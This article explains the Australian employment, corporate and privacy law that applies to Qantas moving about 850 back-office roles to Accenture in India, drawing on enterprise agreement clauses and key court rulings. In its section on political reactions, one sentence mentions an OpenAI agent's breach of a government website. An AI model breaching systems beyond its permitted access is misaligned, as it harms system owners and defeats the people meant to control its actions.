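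The "corporate brain" argument fits Telstra and Bunnings better than Qantas, which is starting with other kinds of office work and building up its own technology team. But the concern about first jobs applies to Qantas too. A graduate who spends two years matching invoices learns which suppliers overcharge and which departments overspend, and may run the finance team fifteen years later. If those junior jobs are in India, Qantas will have to find its future finance managers some other way.

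## What must Qantas do before the roles can go?

Australian law lets a company hand its back-office work to a contractor abroad, whether its motive is AI, lower wages or both. Before Qantas dismisses the people who did the work, it has to consult many of them, look for other jobs it could reasonably give them, and provide notice and redundancy pay. How much it owes each person depends largely on whether the ASU's enterprise agreement covers them. An enterprise agreement is a collective contract between an employer and its staff that adds to the minimum conditions in the Fair Work Act 2009. Staff vote on it and the Fair Work Commission approves it.

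### Who the ASU agreement covers

Qantas and the ASU are now on their thirteenth agreement. Australian Aviation reported in December 2025 that about 60% of the employees who voted supported it, and it raises pay by 14% between then and 2028. It was in force by the time of a 2026 Fair Work Commission decision, which FairWorkMate's *Application by Qantas Airways Limited* (2026) summarises. The clauses described below come from the previous agreement, the Fair Work Commission's *Australian Services Union (Qantas Airways Limited) Agreement 12* (2023). Agreement 13 may have changed some of them, in which case its terms apply instead.

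Agreement 12 covered everyone whose work fell within nine "Airline Officer" grades, in any part of the airline. An accounts clerk or a junior procurement officer at Mascot would probably be covered. At the two "Senior Professional" levels above those grades, the agreement covered only people in listed business areas that keep flights running each day, such as airports, engineering and freight. Finance, procurement, marketing and human resources as a whole were not on the list, though "Learning & Development" was.

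The agreement therefore did not cover a senior analyst in finance, though it did cover someone on the same grade in engineering. Many of the better-paid people among the 850 are probably not covered either. Qantas has not said how many of the affected employees the current agreement covers.

Coverage depends on the work a person does, and Qantas has misjudged it before. In the Fair Work Ombudsman's *Enforceable Undertaking*, a settlement with the workplace regulator, the airline admitted that between 2011 and 2019 it had failed to apply earlier ASU agreements to employees entitled to them. The breaches included clauses on consultation and redundancy pay. Employees with senior-sounding titles and individual contracts have good reason to check which grade their job belongs to.

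Employees outside the agreement rely on the Act and on any award that covers their job. Awards set minimum conditions for an industry or occupation, and they also require consultation over major change. But many managers and senior specialists have no award, so the airline's public promise to consult may go beyond what the law requires for them.

### Consultation starts after the decision

Under Agreement 12, Qantas's duty to consult over a major change began once the airline had made a "definite decision" to introduce it. Qantas then had to tell the affected employees and the ASU as early as practicable, explain the likely effects, discuss ways to avoid or reduce them, and promptly consider any responses. Under awards, the duty to consult begins at much the same point.

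This timing helps explain the quarrel over August. Qantas maintained that it had not decided anything about Accenture, and if so, the clause did not yet oblige it to consult anyone. By November it had made the decision and had a partner. Agreement 12 already contained this clause, which expressly covers changes in technology. So when the ASU complained in May about missing consultation requirements, it presumably wanted something stronger, such as a say before management decided.

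Tribunals have long held that consultation must give staff a real chance to influence the employer, but Qantas can listen, disagree and go ahead. It can also withhold confidential information if disclosure would harm its interests, and that information could well include the price it pays Accenture. The union would then be arguing for alternatives without knowing the price they had to beat.

The redundancy part of the agreement is more demanding. It commits Qantas to try to minimise redundancies first, and to start a redundancy programme only after exhausting those means. Before making anyone compulsorily redundant, Qantas has to investigate several options and consult the ASU on them:

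- redeployment, including "job swaps", in which someone whose role is ending trades places with a colleague who is willing to leave
- using up accumulated leave, or taking unpaid leave
- part-time work or job sharing
- asking for volunteers.

Reduced hours and extra leave suit a temporary drop in work better than a permanent transfer to India. Job swaps and voluntary redundancies are more promising, because Qantas is keeping other head-office roles and some of the people in them may want to leave. A payroll officer whose job is moving could replace a colleague with similar skills who would gladly accept a redundancy payout.

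Qantas has made a firm decision about the first four departments, but it could argue that it need not consult on later waves because it has not yet settled those changes. The ASU raised the same problem over the February redundancies. Early notice would help employees in the later waves because they could retrain or apply for vacancies while their own jobs still existed.

The Fair Work Act adds a separate duty when an employer decides to dismiss 15 or more people for economic, technological or structural reasons. The employer must notify the government and any union it knows has members among them, and give that union a chance to discuss how to avoid or reduce the dismissals. If the employer skips this step, the Commission can order it to correct the omission but cannot order it to take anyone back.

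If the ASU thinks Qantas is not consulting properly, affected employees, represented by the union, can take a dispute to the Commission, which can ultimately impose a decision. But Agreement 12 barred the Commission from making interim or "status quo" orders in such a dispute, so the union could not use this route to stop the handover while the dispute continued. The union could ask the Federal Court for an injunction, but it would need a serious case that Qantas was breaking the law or the agreement.

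### Redeployment, notice and pay

Agreement 12 gave some practical support to the redeployment that Hudson promised. An employee who moved to a lower-paid job kept their old rate of pay for six months. An employee who had to move house for a new job, as most Sydney staff would for the Adelaide technology roles, was entitled to the normal transfer costs under company policy. Redundant employees had preference when Qantas advertised vacancies externally, but those who had turned down reasonable redeployment had to wait 12 months to qualify.

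Every employee was entitled to at least four weeks' notice. Anyone who wanted to stay could ask for a review within four working days of receiving notice, and the notice period paused while Qantas carried out the review.

Redundancy pay was far above the legal minimum for long-serving staff. The agreement gave three weeks' pay for each of the first five years of service and four weeks for each year after that, up to 95 weeks. (People employed before October 1996 had a separate addition for their earlier service.)

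| Completed years of service | Agreement 12 | Fair Work Act minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 10 | 35 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 25 | 95 weeks | 12 weeks |

A clerk earning A$90,000 with ten years' service would receive about A$61,000 in redundancy pay under the agreement, compared with A$21,000 under the Act. After 20 years the payment would be 75 weeks' pay, or about A$130,000. That is slightly more than the A$125,000 that the low case in the savings estimate allows for all the one-off costs of moving a role. The low case also assumes that Qantas saves A$50,000 a year on each role, so recovering the A$130,000 would take more than two and a half years. The agreement does not prevent the move, but it makes redeploying experienced staff, or waiting for them to retire, more attractive.

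If Accenture's Australian business hires some of the Qantas staff within three months of their leaving, to do substantially the same work, their enterprise agreement normally goes with them. The Commission can order otherwise. In the decision FairWorkMate summarises, 133 customer service employees were moving to Qantas from two of its regional subsidiaries, and the Commission put them under Agreement 13 instead of their old agreements. The ASU supported that. The rule doesn't protect jobs that go to India, and it could discourage Accenture from hiring Qantas staff in Australia, since Accenture would inherit their conditions.

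### Why outsourced work can still be a redundancy

A dismissed employee can usually claim unfair dismissal if an award or enterprise agreement covers the job, or if the employee earns less than a threshold, which was A$183,100 in 2025–26. The claim fails if the dismissal was a "genuine redundancy". HRD's *When is there 'genuine redundancy'?* lists the three conditions in section 389 of the Act. The employer must no longer need anyone to do the job because its operational requirements have changed. It must have met any duty to consult in an award or agreement. And it must not have been reasonable to redeploy the person within its own business or that of an associated entity, which for Qantas would include Jetstar.

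Qantas can meet the first condition even if an Accenture employee in India takes over the Sydney clerk's work of matching the laundry's invoice to the delivery record. The Commission looks at whether the employer still needs one of its own employees in that job, not at whether someone elsewhere still does the tasks.

A software developer at an Australian travel management company tested this after losing her job in December 2024. HRD's *Outsourcing to overseas provider* reports that her employer had outsourced parts of its finance, data, technology and security functions to a provider in India. Some of her tasks went to India, her colleagues took on others, and the rest stopped. The Commission accepted that the company no longer needed anyone to do her job.

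She also called the consultation superficial. The company had held a group meeting in September, but her individual meeting took place on 25 November and she had to respond by the next day. The Commission found that this consultation satisfied the award. It also accepted that a vacant engineering post paying at least A$150,000, compared with her A$131,000, was a promotion, which the company did not have to give her.

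The case is similar to the Qantas plan and discouraging for Qantas staff, especially anyone hoping for a more senior technology job. But the decision concerned one person's circumstances and applied an award. Agreement 12 set out a longer list of things Qantas had to try, so Qantas would find it harder to defend allowing a single day for feedback.

### What the Helensburgh decision changes

Qantas is most exposed on redeployment, because of a 2025 judgment about a coal mine. Helensburgh Coal dismissed 22 employees during a downturn while contractors kept working at the mine. The employees argued that the company could have given them the contractors' work. The company replied that the Commission could consider only jobs the company actually had available.

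In August 2025 the High Court of Australia unanimously rejected that argument in *Helensburgh Coal Pty Ltd v Bartley & Ors* (2025). The Commission may ask whether an employer could have changed how it uses its workforce to create a position for someone who would otherwise be redundant. The Commission had found that moving these employees into the contractors' work would have been reasonable, and the High Court let that finding stand.

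Kennedys' *High Court redundancy ruling allows FWC to question if all possible redeployment*, a law firm's note, advises that employers must now consider "all possible redeployment options". That is prudent but goes further than the ruling, which concerned what the Commission may examine. An employer does not have to replace its contractors whenever it cuts staff. The facts still matter. Mondaq's *High Court clarifies scope of genuine redundancy under the Fair Work Act* highlights that contractors at Helensburgh were doing a large volume of work and that the employees would have needed little or no retraining to take it over.

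The judgment bears most directly on contractors who stay in Qantas's Australian offices. Suppose a finance officer's job moves to India while an agency contractor prepares similar reports for another team. The officer could argue that Qantas should have ended the contractor's engagement and offered her the work. Showing that there was no vacancy on the day she left would no longer be enough, because expected departures and jobs she could learn with modest training could count too.

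The officer could also argue, with some force, that Qantas should have given her the work it had just sent to Accenture, since she was already doing it and needs no training. But the mine used contractors before and after the dismissals and could use fewer of them without changing its plans, whereas at Qantas the transfer is the reason for the redundancy. Redeploying her into her old work would mean cancelling part of the outsourcing, and Qantas would reply that the work now belongs to Accenture's operation in another country. The Commission would probably accept that reply for work done in India, but it might look more closely at work that Accenture's staff do in Sydney.

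Even a successful claim would do little to stop the deal. If Qantas lost the genuine-redundancy defence, the Commission would still have to decide whether the dismissal was harsh, unjust or unreasonable. If it was, the Commission could reinstate the employee or award compensation of up to 26 weeks' pay. Helensburgh is useful to individual employees, and it gives Qantas a reason to review its contractors before dismissing anyone.

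### The 2020 ground-handling case

Qantas has already paid heavily for an outsourcing decision. In November 2020, with most of its fleet grounded by the pandemic, it announced that contractors would take over baggage handling and other ground work, affecting more than 2,000 roles. According to the BBC's *Coronavirus*, Qantas expected to save about US$74 million (roughly A$100 million) a year and avoid spending on equipment such as aircraft tugs.

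The Transport Workers' Union sued. The Fair Work Act forbids an employer to take "adverse action" against employees, such as dismissing them, because they have or may use certain rights at work. One of these is the right to strike lawfully while bargaining for a new agreement. Many of the ground staff would have been able to strike lawfully in 2021, when Qantas hoped to be flying again.

In these cases the employer has to prove that it did not act for the forbidden reason. Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court of Australia accepted that Qantas had real commercial reasons for the outsourcing, which covered ten airports. But in July 2021 he found that Qantas had not proved that avoiding future strikes and bargaining was no substantial part of its motive. One such reason was enough to make the outsourcing unlawful, even alongside several lawful ones. That December, in *Transport Workers’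 Union of Australia v Qantas Airways Limited (No 4)* (2021), he declined to order that the workers get their jobs back. Qantas appealed on liability, and the High Court unanimously dismissed its final appeal in September 2023.

Qantas agreed in December 2024 to pay A$120 million in compensation to 1,820 former employees. In August 2025 Justice Lee imposed a further A$90 million penalty, the largest an Australian court had imposed for a breach of employment law, and ordered Qantas to pay A$50 million of it to the union. He doubted that the airline's remorse was wholly genuine. Together the two sums equalled about two years of the savings Qantas had hoped for. HRKatha's *Will Qantas-Accenture partnership shift up to 1,000 back-office jobs to India?* (August 2026) cited the case as a reason to expect close scrutiny of any new offshoring.

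Under the ruling, Qantas could have legally signed the same outsourcing contracts if its only reason had been cost. When Lee considered compensation in 2024, he found that Qantas would have outsourced the work lawfully about a year later anyway, which limited the wages the workers could recover.

Seeking cheaper labour and wanting to use AI are both lawful reasons to move the work. If the critics are right that Qantas stressed AI to make an ordinary cost cut look better, that would not bring the Accenture deal within the 2021 ruling. A challenger would need grounds to allege that Qantas moved the work partly to escape the ASU agreement, future bargaining or union activity. The union has not publicly alleged this. The timing is also less suspicious than in 2020, because employees generally cannot strike lawfully until their agreement reaches its expiry date, and this one provides pay rises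 until 2028. But if anyone sued, Qantas would have to prove its reasons, so what executives wrote about Project iQ could matter a great deal.

### What has to stay in Australia

The Qantas Sale Act 1992, which governed the airline's privatisation, requires Qantas's constitution to keep the head office in Australia. At least two-thirds of the directors must be Australian citizens, and foreigners may own no more than 49% of the company. Australia must also remain the principal operational centre for the airline's scheduled international services, judged by comparing its facilities there with those in any other country.

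The Act lists administration as an example of those facilities, so moving office work to India counts in the comparison. But so do maintenance, catering, training and flight operations, most of which Qantas will still have in Australia. The Act does not set a minimum number of head-office jobs, so Qantas could move far more than 850 roles and still comply, provided that its head office still functioned as a head office.

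Privacy law allows Qantas to move the work to India but regulates how it handles personal information. Under the Privacy Act 1988, a company that discloses personal information overseas must usually take reasonable steps to make sure the recipient follows the Australian Privacy Principles, and it generally remains accountable if the recipient breaches them. In practice, Qantas would limit what Accenture's staff can see, write security rules into the contract and check that Accenture follows them.

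The four departments hold different kinds of data. The ordinary rules apply to the customer names, email addresses and travel histories that marketing may use. Most supplier records concern companies and so are not personal information, but a sole trader's bank details and the mobile number of the laundry's manager are. The Act has long exempted a private employer's handling of staff records when it relates directly to the employment, so a payroll file can have weaker protection than a frequent flyer's email address. A contractor cannot rely on that exemption, because it is not the employer.

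Customers have some reason to worry about their data. In 2025 an attacker went through a call centre to reach customer data on an outside company's platform. The breach exposed the personal information of more than five million Australians, Information Age reported, and some of it later appeared on the dark web. The privacy regulator concluded that the available evidence did not suggest Qantas was likely to have breached its obligations. The law requires companies to take reasonable precautions, but data can leak even when they do. Days before the Accenture announcement, Qantas was also checking whether an attack on a travel technology supplier had exposed more data.

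### Does Qantas have to prove that AI caused the cuts?

The genuine-redundancy test requires a change in the employer's operational needs, and switching to a cheaper contractor can meet it as easily as adopting new software. Agreement 12 also required Qantas to tell employees and the ASU why it was ending jobs, and the Fair Work Act requires it to give reasons in the notice of a large redundancy. Neither requires Qantas to say how many roles went because of AI and how many because of offshoring.

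Company law also bars a listed company from misleading investors, and a forecast made without reasonable grounds can count as misleading. That could matter if Qantas promised shareholders specific savings from AI, but so far it has not. New York State has gone slightly further than Australia by adding a question about automation to its form for mass-layoff notices, though employers do not have to prove their answers.

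Federal politicians have not proposed to close this gap. Albanese called AI an "enormous opportunity" while announcing the response to an OpenAI agent's breach of a government website, Jose and Chen reported, which may be why he talked about the technology and not about India. A government spokesperson said workers should see the benefits of new technology and that employers should invest in the skills to use it. That investment would help a marketing analyst who stays at Qantas more than a clerk whose job has moved, and the statement does not commit the government to anything. Leigh expressed disappointment at the offshoring but did not make a proposal either.

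Pocock went furthest, demanding in the statement CPA published that workers' rights and job security come first and that workers get a fair share of the gains from AI. The Greens contrasted the cuts with the A$6.8 million Hudson received last financial year and the A$2.7 billion in public money Qantas got during the pandemic, partly to keep its staff employed. Pocock also attacked Labor for giving Accenture government contracts, citing a Bureau of Meteorology website project whose cost she said had grown from A$4 million to A$96 million.

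But she did not propose a specific rule, such as a duty to publish the number of jobs moved abroad or to consult before signing an outsourcing contract. Either would have changed what Qantas had to do in 2026. By early December, neither a bill responding to the deal nor an outcome of the consultation appears to have become public.
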